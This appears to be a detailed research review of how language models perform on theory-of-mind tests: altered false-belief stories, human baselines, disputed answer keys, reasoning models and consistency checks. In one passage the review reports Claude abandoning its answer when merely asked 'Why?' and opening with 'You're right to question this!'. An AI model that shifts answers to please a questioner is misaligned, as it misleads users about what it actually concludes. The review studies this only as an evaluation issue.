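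Pi and colleagues conclude that the models do more than match patterns but lack a robust theory of mind. They argue that the repaired stories resemble Kosinski's originals no more closely than the ones the models failed, so a model that succeeds only on stories close to its training text should have failed both. They also argue that a reasoner with a robust theory of mind would not need to be told that Anna recognises the ice cream.

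The second half has better support than the first, which rules out only one kind of pattern, a general resemblance to the classic story. A cruder rule, such as naming the contents whenever "recognises" appears next to "what is inside", could also produce most of the gain. Pi and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only seven of countless possible edits and that something else about the successful sentence might explain the improvement.

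### Is "seeing implies knowing" part of theory of mind?

Pi and colleagues also take their results to support the view that altered stories create auxiliary task demands, which are things a test requires besides the ability researchers want to measure. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that working out that Anna recognises the ice cream is a crucial part of theory of mind. A test can fairly require this step if it is part of theory of mind, but if it is an auxiliary demand, GPT-4's failure is weak evidence about its theory of mind.

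The idea of auxiliary task demands comes from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, illustrate it with arithmetic. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Putting the same sums into word problems adds a demand on reading. A test with fewer auxiliary demands is therefore a purer measure of the ability being tested, but not necessarily an easier test.

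The researchers measured the effect on 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They tested each ability with a more demanding and a less demanding method. In one example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. The correct answer is $1.50, but the tempting one is $3. The more demanding method required the model to write the answer, while the other only compared the probabilities it gave to $1.50 and $3. For word prediction, the researchers either asked the model what word was likely to come next or read the probability directly.

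The less demanding method generally gave better results, and its advantage tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and judgements of grammar, but not for puzzles like the one about the coat. The advantage also shrank as a single model was trained, on the two abilities that Hu and Frank tracked. A demanding test can thus make a small model seem to lack an ability that a less demanding test would reveal.

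None of this work was on theory of mind, and it doesn't explain the failures on altered stories very well. Ullman used the undemanding method, reading off probabilities, and GPT-3.5 still failed the transparent-bag story. Hu and Frank's results also suggest that a more capable model should cope better with an auxiliary demand, but GPT-4 scored 20.4% on the transparent container and GPT-3.5 scored 22.1%.

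Hu and Frank mostly considered the demands created by how a question is asked. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman himself, extend the idea to the demands of understanding what happens in the story. If a model fails because it does not know what "transparent" means, or cannot fit that fact into a social situation, they would hesitate to call this a failure of theory of mind. They point out that psychologists found signs of theory of mind in younger children by removing such demands. They recommend listing the auxiliary demands of every test and including control questions that show whether a model can meet them.

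A reviewer of the human-participant study described below disagreed. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for that study, the reviewer argues that the original Sally-Anne story also requires physical knowledge. Readers have to understand that Sally cannot see the marble move because she is out of the room. If knowledge about lines of sight is an auxiliary demand in the transparent version, it is also one in the original, and nobody objected to it when models were passing that test.

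The reviewer is right about this, at least for the link between seeing and knowing.

To understand a false-belief story, the reader must infer that Sally does not know about the move because she did not see it. The transparent-container story relies on the same link between seeing and knowing, except that Anna does know, because she did see. A model could be unaware that plastic can be clear, which is a fact about materials, and still reason well about minds. By this distinction, the SCALPEL results count against GPT-4's reasoning about minds, because it did no better when the researchers supplied the fact about the material but improved when they told it what Anna looked at and recognised.

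Inferring what people know from what they see also matters for judging intention, because accounts of real harm seldom state what someone recognised. The cocktail story states whether Cindy thought the drink was alcoholic. If it stated only that she watched the barman pour in the rum, readers would still conclude that she knew, and would blame her for giving the drink to a driver. A model that can't draw that conclusion without the words "she recognised the rum" could mistake deliberate harm for an accident.

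### How people answer the same stories

Ullman assumed that his changes would not confuse anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, checked this with 757 native English speakers aged 18 to 70, recruited online. Each person read only one story, so nobody could learn the pattern from earlier ones.

The three basic stories were about John's cat, Lucy's orange juice and Grace's chocolate biscuits. Each had five versions, the standard false-belief form and one for each of Ullman's four changes to the moved-object story: transparent containers, "on" in place of "in", advance notice of the move, and a question about the person who moved the object. About 50 people read each of the 15 stories. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 chat model answered every story 15 times, always in a fresh chat.

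People did well when somebody had told the character about the move and when the question was about the mover. They failed the stories with transparent containers and those with "on", where they were likely to answer that the character would look where he or she had left the object. The models make the same mistake. Both GPT models failed these two kinds of story and also the ones in which somebody had told the character about the move. Llama 2 did about as badly overall but consistently passed the question about the mover. Strachan and colleagues chart the average scores and describe them in words, but don't give percentages.

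This weakens some of the earlier evidence. GPT-4's zeros in Shapira and colleagues' test, which looked like the most damning result in the literature, come from the two kinds of change that people also fail on.

People and models differ more clearly on the stories with advance notice. In one, Mia texts Lucy that she is going to move the juice to the fridge, and Lucy believes her. People could use that information, but the GPT models did not. Even this difference may depend on how the question is asked, since GPT-4 got most of the comparable questions right in Shapira and colleagues' format, which included a worked example and written options.

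All the study's altered stories are about moved objects, so it has no results for the transparent popcorn bag or Anna's ice cream, and no human score to compare with GPT-4's 20.4%. Pi and colleagues nevertheless cite it as showing that people did relatively poorly on the transparent version of the unexpected contents task, and Hu and colleagues mention it directly after discussing the popcorn bag. People might do much better on the container stories, where the character has the object in her hands or in front of her and the question is about what she believes or likes.

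The answers to the moved-object stories are less obvious than they seem. When Lucy comes home, the question is where she will look for the juice. She would have no need to look if she had already seen it in the glass-fronted cabinet, so the question suggests that she hasn't. The stories keep the line that she doesn't know what happened while she was away, which suggests the same thing. She might also turn to the plastic box out of habit before noticing anything. Grace's habit is even stronger, since she takes a biscuit from the same container on every visit.

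Strachan and colleagues noticed that people failed the two kinds of story in which the character can learn the truth only after coming back, and passed the two in which the character knew it beforehand. Readers may take the question to be about what the character will do on walking through the door, when the old location is still a sensible answer. This does not explain every error, because people also got the stories with "on" wrong, even though the character looks around the room in them.

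The reviewer was not persuaded that people's mistakes excuse the models. If someone claims that a machine has learned to multiply and it then fails new problems, pointing out that people get some wrong too is a poor defence. The models seemed much worse than people, and the paper did not establish whether both went wrong for the same reason. Hu and colleagues also note that the models did significantly worse. Both points are fair, but they concern the size of the gap and don't support the assumption that anyone with a theory of mind finds the stories trivial.

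SCALPEL could help answer the reviewer's question about reasons. Pi and colleagues suggest using it to find where people rely on shortcuts. One could add to the juice story that Lucy sees the carton in the cabinet, and then that she recognises it. One could then compare which addition leads people to answer correctly again and which does so for GPT-4.

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that 17 of the studies it covered, or 34.7%, compared models with people on the same task. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues made such a comparison with children in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023). They rewrote standard tests, departing from the originals to varying degrees, and gave them to 11 models, 37 children aged seven or eight and 36 aged nine or ten. According to Hu and colleagues, models trained to follow instructions could outperform the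 children.

The older assumption about people still shapes how researchers describe the field. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing models' sensitivity to beliefs falls short of people's and breaks down under minor changes to the story. But people's performance also breaks down on two of Ullman's four changes to the moved-object story.

### Stories whose right answer is open to dispute

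In some altered stories, such as the one where Sam cannot read the bag's label, a careful reader could reject the answer scored as correct. In others, that answer is defensible, but the wording makes it harder to reach.

Hu and colleagues discuss an item from Shapira and colleagues' collection about a hard drive of audio files labeled "video files". A newly hired engineer finds the drive, her boss tells her that it contains audio and that she should ignore the label, and she then reads the label. According to the answer key, she believes her boss. But the story introduces the label with "yet, confusingly", which leads the reader to expect someone to be confused. People may be better at ignoring such a hint when they know they are taking a test. Models trained to be helpful may give too much weight to anything a user mentions, including a false label.

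Strictly irrelevant details can cause the same problem. Hu and colleagues imagine a story about a transparent popcorn bag which adds that Sam can neither smell nor taste what is in it. If the story were acted out with dolls, this detail would add nothing, because nobody expects to taste popcorn through plastic. But readers of a written story assume that each sentence is there for a reason, and they may conclude that Sam can judge the contents only by the label. An edit meant to preserve the answer can therefore lead readers to a different one.

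Experts write test items with disputable answers too. The reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour proposed a story in which Anna leaves her purse with Beth, with concert tickets in the side pocket. While Anna is away, Beth only thinks about taking the tickets out, but after Anna returns, Beth moves them to the front pocket. The reviewer counted it as an error when GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket. But nothing in the story indicates that Anna was watching when Beth moved the tickets. The reviewer guessed that developmental psychologists who skimmed the story would also get it wrong.

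Disagreement among people can reveal such items. Strachan and colleagues also used stories about faux pas, in which a speaker causes offence without knowing some relevant fact. Another reviewer thought that one of these stories, about an apple pie, did not settle what the speaker knew, and ChatGPT had given the same answer. The researchers checked the human results and found that only 78.4% of people had given the official answer. They then changed the example printed in the paper to a story on which 92.2% had agreed.

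In another of these stories, Alice wins a competition and tells Emma she is sorry about Emma's story, before Emma has heard the results. The question is whether Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard. She did not when she spoke, but she probably did once Emma asked what she meant. People and models gave both "no" and "yes" answers, and Strachan and colleagues accepted "yes" as correct for this item. Leaving the item out did not change their overall results.

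For a fair test, researchers should test each story on people before giving it to models, with a separate group for each story, as in the study of the altered stories. If nearly everyone gives the same answer and the text supports it, the researchers can count that answer as correct. If people disagree, the researchers should rewrite the story, accept more than one answer, or compare how often people and models give each answer.

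If most people disagree with the answer key, that is better treated as a sign that the story or question needs fixing than as a reason to adopt their answer. If their answer became the key, the right answer to Lucy's transparent-container story might be the place where she left the juice, and GPT-4 would pass by repeating the standard false-belief answer. Fixing her story could mean deleting the line about what she doesn't know and asking where she thinks the juice is after she has looked around the kitchen. Asking separately whether she can see the juice from where she stands would show whether a wrong answer comes from misjudging what is visible through the glass or from failing to infer what she knows from what she sees.

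How strict the answer key should be also depends on the purpose. Hu and colleagues want the purest test for scientific questions, but they accept a harsher standard for a model that will deal with people in situations where someone could get hurt. In those situations, a model that misjudges what a person has seen is a hazard even if half the public would make the same mistake.

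## Larger models and models trained to reason

Most of the models in the tests above date from 2024 or earlier and were not reasoning models. Newer models do better on false-belief stories and on many of Ullman's alterations. However, part of the gain on false-belief stories comes from models becoming more likely to treat characters as mistaken, which lowers their scores when a character knows the truth.

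### What size and training text contribute

Companies seldom disclose the size of their models or the text they train on, so open models are best for studying the effects of either. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Sean Trott and colleagues gave 41 open models 192 passages in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. In half of the passages the first character sees the move, so a model that always names the old place scores 50%. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places, without letting it write any reasoning steps first.

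The average score was 56.4%. Only 14 of the 41 models reliably distinguished a character who had seen the move from one who had not. Versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters scored highest, at 74.5%. The 613 people who each read one passage scored 82.7%. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about eight percentage points, though the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 did worse than the 13-billion one.

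Size doesn't help without enough training text. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) tested copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia, another open family, saved at different points in training. The Pythia models, trained on roughly a tenth as much text, performed at chance whatever their size. The smallest OLMo 2 model improved little despite its larger amount of training text. The two larger ones improved, but only late in the first stage of training. In general, models could report where the object was and who had moved it before they could predict where the character would look.

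These two studies also show that the word "thinks" itself pushes models towards the false-belief answer, a possibility that Ullman's eight stories left open. The passages ended either with "John thinks the book is in the" or with "John looks for the book in the", and models favoured the old place more after "thinks", even when John had seen the book move. People did the same, to a similar degree. The word may work as a hint that John is wrong, since someone who agreed with him would more naturally say that he *knows* where the book is.

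In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, this habit appeared late in training. Accuracy on true-belief passages with "thinks" dropped suddenly at about the time accuracy on some false-belief passages rose. When one character moved the object and the other missed the move, the model also wrongly favoured the old place for the character who had moved it. GPT-3.5 had made a similar mistake about Mark and the cat. So a model can improve on false-belief stories partly by learning that somebody in such stories is wrong, without tracking which character it is.

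### New versions of Ullman's stories

Ullman's paper has been online since February 2023, so later models may have been trained on its stories and answers. To avoid this problem, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote one new story for each of the eight alterations. They tested four reasoning models: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5 at high effort, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3-mini. They tested Claude both with and without reasoning, because it was the only one whose reasoning they could switch off.

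In the new transparent-container story, Jake finds a see-through shoe box with children's toys inside and "nike shoes" on the label. In another story, a friend has told him about the toys, and in a third, he packed the box and wrote the label himself. The story about a label that Sam cannot read became one about a road sign, in which Jake, who cannot read, wants to drive to Leiden. In the moved-object stories, Adu leaves a flower somewhere and Lin moves it.

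For each story, the researchers scored the answers to two questions by hand. After rescaling, a correct answer with a correct explanation earned 1, a near miss or a change of mind earned 0.5, and a failure earned 0. The table shows the average score across the two questions. The paper also lists a story about the character who moved the flower, but gives no scores for it.

| Alteration | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | R1 | Grok-3-mini | GPT-5 |
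|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Road sign that Jake cannot read | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Friend told him about the toys | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jake wrote the label himself | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lin phones Adu about the move | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Average of the five rows above** | **1.00** | **0.70** | **0.90** | **0.90** | **0.85** |
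| Flower in transparent containers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Flower on the containers, not in them | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Claude with reasoning turned on did much better than GPT-3.5 on the first five alterations. GPT-3.5 failed Ullman's belief question every time, whereas Claude got full marks on all ten questions.

Some of the marks that the other models lost may be due to flaws in the questions. GPT-5's only zero among those ten was on a question about which way Jake will turn at the sign. The story doesn't include that information, and the question presupposes that he will turn one way or the other. R1 lost half a mark on "Jake is a shoe enthusiast, he is delighted to find it. True/False?" The difficulty was in interpreting the question and had little to do with Jake's beliefs. R1's chain of thought went back and forth over whether Jake's delight was a claim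 to be judged or a fact of the story, and settled on the second.

The half marks also make it harder to interpret the comparison between Claude with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, Claude first answered that Jake, who had packed the toys and written the label himself, would believe the box held shoes, because the label would "override his memory". Asked "Why?", it switched to toys. De Haan and colleagues gave half a mark for this and took it as a sign that the model had the ability but did not reliably reach the answer. But Claude took "Why?" as a challenge, beginning its reply with "You're right to question this!", and once it gave up on shoes, toys were the only other candidate.

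The researchers asked this follow-up only of models that did not show usable reasoning, so Claude got a second chance only with its reasoning off. In that mode, it lost half a mark six times on the first five alterations. Its score of 0.70 without reasoning and 1.00 with it shows that reasoning helped on these stories, but one story per alteration is too few to estimate reliably how much.

### The flower that Adu should be able to see

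The last two rows look like the old failure. In one story Adu leaves the flower in a transparent bag of water and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the other he leaves it on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In the summary of its reasoning about the second story, Claude called it "a classic false belief task" and so concluded that Adu would look on the chest, the usual answer to that test.

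That answer is defensible, though. In Ullman's version with the cat *on* the basket, John looks around the room before the question comes. The new version says only that Adu enters the room, so a reader could reasonably answer that he will look where he left the flower. People often gave that kind of answer to similar stories in the study by Strachan and colleagues. De Haan and colleagues did not test their own stories on people.

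The missing sentence may not fully explain the failures. Ullman's story with transparent containers didn't include it either, but he reported that GPT-3.5 still failed when he added that John looks carefully around the room. It also failed when the containers were opaque and the cat's tail was sticking out of the box. Whether the newer models would pass with such additions is unknown.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that these two stories are hard because a reader has to picture the scene. People do that without noticing, while a model would have to work out in words that a flower on a suitcase is visible from the door. But the shoe-box story also depends on transparency, and three of the four reasoning models got full marks on it. A simpler difference is that the shoe-box story includes the words "you can see what is inside", whereas readers of the aquarium story have to infer this and are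 told that Adu doesn't know what happened. Adding the shoe-box sentence to the aquarium story would help distinguish the two explanations. A similar sentence made no difference when Pi and colleagues gave it to GPT-4, so a gain for the newer models would itself be informative.

All these results concern models from 2025. They appear in *The Impact of Reasoning on LLM performance in ToM tasks* (de Haan, 2025), a bachelor's thesis completed in August of that year. There seem to be no comparable results on altered stories for models released since then.

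The 2026 studies that include strong models mostly use other tasks. In *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one team asked models how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave the right container a probability close to 100% in all three conditions, while GPT-4o gave it 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. But the right answer always matched the character's false belief, so the test lacked a true-belief control. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), where a model has to act to make somebody believe something, GPT-5 outscored people, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not.

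### False beliefs right, true beliefs wrong

The results of Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* show the need for true-belief controls most clearly. One of their tests, ParaphrasedToMi, was a collection of Sally-Anne-style stories whose wording GPT-3 had varied to make simple patterns less useful. They used 600 questions and reported accuracy on false-belief and true-belief stories separately. The last column of the table gives results from a different test, FANToM, as the share of conversations about which a model answered every question correctly.

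| Model | False belief | True belief | Average | FANToM, all questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted chain of thought | 76.0% | 58.0% | 67.0% | 40.7% |
| o1-preview | 100.0% | 36.0% | 68.0% | 44.4% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 67.8% | 28.3% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 73.0% | 37.9% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 0.0% |
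| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 68.3% | 37.9% |
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5% | 90.0% | 58.8% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did well on the stories in the first column, where GPT-4o did poorly, but it got only 36% right when the character knew the truth (second column). Its wrong answers presumably named the old location, which would mean that it treated the character as mistaken in 64% of the stories where the character was not. GPT-4o made the opposite error, attributing ignorance too rarely.

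This was clearest in o3-mini. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its false-belief score by 37 points and lowered its true-belief score by the same amount, so its average stayed at 64%.

This is not unique to reinforcement learning. Asking GPT-4o for a chain of thought shifted its scores in the same direction, and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the opposite bias. More effort also doesn't always make the bias worse. Kim and colleagues write that true-belief scores fall as effort rises, but de Haan and colleagues correctly point out that o1's score rose from 37% to 49%.

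Schidelko and Rakoczy argue that children fail true-belief stories because the question is odd. Something similar could happen in models trained on hard problems, where the obvious answer is often wrong, but nobody has tested this on ParaphrasedToMi. Some answers in the test's key could also be wrong. When Kim and colleagues had 510 people check 600 scenarios from another test, BigToM, only 249 of the scenarios reached their threshold of 90% agreement. They describe no such check for ParaphrasedToMi.

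Whatever its cause, the bias matters for judgements of intention because a model that readily assumes people missed what happened in front of them would tend to excuse deliberate harm.

The trade-off can be avoided. In Kim and colleagues' thought-tracing procedure, a model goes through the story step by step and writes down what the character could perceive. At each step it proposes four hypotheses about the character's thoughts and weights them by how well they predict what the character does next. With this procedure, the open model Llama 3.3 improved from 44.5% to 62.0% on false beliefs and from 70.0% to 80.5% on true ones.

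Removing the weights lowered GPT-4o's score by about four points on average, and removing the step about perception lowered it by 16. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell by about four and 20 points, respectively. This fits well with Pi and colleagues' results for GPT-4. Models seem not to work out what the character noticed from what happened unless something makes them do it.

### Knowing what someone believes but not what they are after

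MMToM-QA, another of Kim and colleagues' tests, comes closer to testing intention. The model reads about a person searching a home for something, then answers a question about either where the person believes things are or what they are looking for. The researchers replaced the names of rooms and objects with letters because some objects were in places that defied common sense.

At high effort, o1 got 95.1% of the belief questions right but only 59.2% of those about the person's goal. o3-mini, also at high effort, scored 97.1% and 44.9%, and R1 scored 73.5% and 24.5%. Reasoning training had brought some models close to perfect on beliefs but left them poor at working out what the same person wanted.

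Kim and colleagues found a common error among those that remained after thought-tracing. When a person kept coming across an object and leaving it where it was, models tended to conclude that the person was looking for that object. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mistake in GPT-4o. Karen opens a microwave, sees a bag of chips and does not take it, and the model infers that she was searching for chips. Someone who wanted the chips would have taken them, but the model linked Karen to an object she saw without accounting for the purpose of her behaviour.

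### Whole conversations

FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave, so some of them miss what others say. A model answers several kinds of question about each conversation, such as what a particular person believes, who knows a piece of information, and who could answer a question about it. Under the strictest score, the model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every question correctly. It gets no credit if it correctly states that Linda missed the news about a dog but then lists her among the people who know about it.

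The strict score exaggerates small differences in accuracy. Kim and colleagues used 64 conversations with 1,086 questions, or about 17 per conversation. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 88% of single questions right would get all 17 right about 11% of the time, and one that got 95% right would do so 42% of the time. GPT-4o and o1-preview actually scored 11.1% and 44.4%. Mistakes probably cluster, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows that a modest gain in reliability could explain the difference. Just asking GPT-4o for a chain of thought raised its score by nearly as much.

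Newer models don't always do better on FANToM. In tests by Yi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a chain of thought averaged 40.5% on single questions, while the older GPT-4o averaged 45.3%. People averaged 87.5%, though they too did noticeably worse when every answer had to be right.

Yi and colleagues then split the task between the model and an ordinary computer program. The model translated the story into a list of simple formal actions, such as "move", "open" and "tell". The program carried out the actions and recorded where everyone was and what each person had seen or heard. The model then received this record and answered the question. Claude's average on FANToM rose to 79.3%, and its score on the goal questions in MMToM-QA rose from 51.5% to 89.0%.

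The researchers conclude that these tests mostly measure whether a model can parse a story and keep track of events, and that reasoning about beliefs is a smaller part of the difficulty. The result is impressive, but the conclusion depends on what counts as reasoning about beliefs. The program's record includes what each person saw and heard. Working that out is a large part of theory of mind, so the program did some of the reasoning about minds. When the researchers inspected 40 of the errors GPT-4o still made on the other two tests, they found that in 27 the record was correct but the model reasoned from it incorrectly.

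### When longer reasoning hurts

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four that answer directly and found no consistent advantage for reasoning. The reasoning models did better on ToMBench, which covers many kinds of mental state, but slightly worse on ToMATO, which is made up of conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, which asks about beliefs nested up to four deep (what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks). DeepSeek's R1 scored 54.9%, compared with 69.4% for its non-reasoning relative V3, but the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters improved from 58.6% to 68.0% with reasoning turned on.

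More reasoning effort could lower accuracy. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at the lowest effort setting and 69.3% at the highest. R1's wrong answers were mostly very long, most commonly 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues infer that prolonged reasoning collapses on complex questions about minds.

Many of R1's failures may simply be answers that were cut off. The researchers limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is about 8,000 to 10,000 characters at four or five characters a token. This would also explain why Qwen3's smaller model did better when they stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. If the limit also applied to o3's hidden reasoning, its high-effort setting would have suffered most.

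This explanation may not fully account for why removing the multiple-choice options from HiToM markedly improved the reasoning models' performance. When the models had options to choose from, their chains of thought showed them comparing the options to find the most likely one instead of working through the story. A reasoning model can still take a shortcut, even when it writes a long chain of thought.

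### Contamination, new ability or steadier use of an old one

Newer models are more likely to have been trained on the tests. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-4's training data probably included the older collections of theory-of-mind tasks, so the model may have memorised their wording. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* says such contamination is virtually impossible to detect when developers keep the training data private.

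However, contamination is a poor explanation for the results on the stories about Jake and Adu, because those stories were new. If the models had instead learned Ullman's alterations and their official answers from his paper, they should also have passed the two flower stories, whose originals the paper describes in the same detail. Contamination also can't easily explain why Claude did better with reasoning on, because both settings use the same trained model. It remains a serious worry for high scores on the standard Sally-Anne story, which reasoning models often identify by name.

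Some evidence from inside a model also counts against pure memorisation. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found components that respond when a representation no longer matches the world, whether it is a false belief or an outdated photograph. Memorising a story about Sally's false belief would do little to explain the response to photographs.

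De Haan and colleagues think reasoning training made models more reliable at using abilities they already had. They cite Yang Yue and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model find solutions that the underlying model could already reach in some of its attempts. They also note that Claude, without being asked, sometimes listed what each character believed before it answered, a technique that earlier researchers had to build into their prompts. On a test about who knows what in a group of friends, Claude scored 100% with reasoning on and 92% with it off.

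GPT-4o's results support the view that training models to reason makes an existing ability steadier rather than creating a new one. Asking GPT-4o for a chain of thought closed most of the gap between its scores and o1-preview's on both ParaphrasedToMi and FANToM, with no further training. If the training had created a new ability, a prompt should not have been enough to bring out so much of it. But the ParaphrasedToMi results also show that "steadier" doesn't accurately describe part of the change. A model that goes from missing false beliefs to seeing them everywhere has become steadier only on stories in which a character does hold a false belief.

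De Haan and colleagues propose a test of their view but did not run it. The test would give the underlying model, before its reasoning training, many attempts at each question and count the question as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the model already had the ability, enough attempts should reveal it. This works in mathematics, where a lucky guess is unlikely. But the flower question has only two possible answers, the chest or the suitcase, so ten random guesses would include the right one 99.9% of the time. To be informative about theory of mind, the test would have to grade the explanations too, or require a whole set of correct answers in a single attempt, as FANToM does.

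## Whether right answers carry over to new settings and to action

A model can answer correctly about a single story, even a carefully altered one, by luck or by following a familiar pattern. A person who understands other people can also make the same prediction when the story is about films instead of fruit, infer what someone wanted from what they did, and use these conclusions to decide what to do. Several studies test whether language models can do the same.

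### Fruit in containers and films at a festival

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) defines a theory of mind as one set of principles about how beliefs, desires and costs produce behaviour. These principles may differ from the ones humans use. By this definition, a model with a theory of mind should apply its principles systematically, carry them over to any setting with the same structure, and reach compatible conclusions whether it predicts actions from mental states or infers mental states from actions.

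In the first test, ContainerWorld, GPT-4o has to predict which of two containers Jason will open. He stands in a corner of a room beside a closed box, and a covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes either both fruits or only one.

The researchers generated all 243 possible versions of the story, from nine combinations of beliefs about the two containers, three of desires and nine of actual contents. They compared the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to "box" and "basket" with the output of HumanToM, a rule-based program that weighs what Jason believes and wants against the effort of the walk. They also made simpler versions of the program that ignore one or more of these factors, to check whether GPT-4o's answers matched one of those more closely.

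GPT-4o agreed best with the full program. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jason should nearly always open the box. Walking to the basket is worthwhile only if he dislikes one fruit, believes the box holds nothing else, and believes the basket holds some of the fruit he likes. That happens in four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires, so a program that always answers "box" would match HumanToM 85% of the time. Still, GPT-4o's answers matched HumanToM better than they matched that simpler program, and it sometimes correctly sent Jason across the room.

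MovieWorld has the same logical structure as ContainerWorld, with genres in place of fruits and waiting in place of walking, so every ContainerWorld story has an exact counterpart. The character is at a foreign film festival and doesn't speak the local language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so he can't see both. Each film is action, romance or a mixture of the two.

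HumanToM was again the best match, but the agreement was lower, and the second-best match was a program that ignores beliefs. The researchers then correlated GPT-4o's answers in one world with its answers to the matching stories in the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that one set of answers perfectly predicted the other.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the worlds | 95% confidence interval |
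|---|---|---|
| What the character will do | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What he believes, given his action and desires | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| What he likes, given his action and beliefs | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| Both beliefs and desires, given his action | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

Right answers carried over fairly well for beliefs but hardly at all for desires. This is a problem for judging intention, because working out what someone intended usually means working out what they wanted.

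The figure for actions may be a little unfair to GPT-4o. Waiting an hour and a half is a bigger burden than walking 50 steps, so a sensible reader might expect Jason to cross a room for an apple but not to wait that long for a romance. The paper gives no human correlations that would show how much this matters. The difference does little to explain the result on desires, though, because somebody who waits for a film because he believes it is a romance presumably likes romance, just as somebody who crosses the room for apples likes apples.

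### Whether the explanation explains the action

The third study uses a single setting and checks whether GPT-4o's inferences agree with its own predictions. Suppose Jason believes that the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, and he walks to the basket. If GPT-4o infers that he likes only apples, it should also predict that someone with those beliefs who likes only apples will go to the basket. If it infers that he likes only oranges, but predicts that such a person would go to the box, its inference doesn't explain why Jason went to the basket.

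Muchovej and colleagues scored this in two ways. The strict one uses Bayes' rule. For a mental state *m*, an action *a* and the other known mental states *n*:

P(*m* | *a*, *n*) ∝ P(*a*, *n* | *m*) × P(*m*)

Muchovej and colleagues used GPT-4o's own predictions of actions to calculate what it should infer from an action, then correlated this with what it did infer. A more lenient score required only that the inferred mental state, when fed back into the prediction task, produce the action Jason had taken, so many different mental states could pass. GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect scores that a single causal model should give, on both measures and in both worlds. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are "unrelated", but imperfect scores are not enough to show that.

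This design can catch answers that each look reasonable but can't all come from the same view of Jason, a fault that altered stories miss. It also needs no answer key, because it checks only whether the model's answers fit together.

The evidence covers only one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o tested in November 2024. The researchers read off the model's probabilities, so it could not produce a chain of thought. An earlier version of the paper, in a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), *ToM4AI 2025*, had a title about large language models in general, and the current title is rightly narrower. There seem to be no results from this test for reasoning models.

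### Knowing that Mary does not know

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories that language models wrote and three human checkers approved. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story has three questions. For this one, they are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can.

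The table shows some of the 21 models in the updated paper. Guessing would score 50% on every question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 64.4% | 9.6% |
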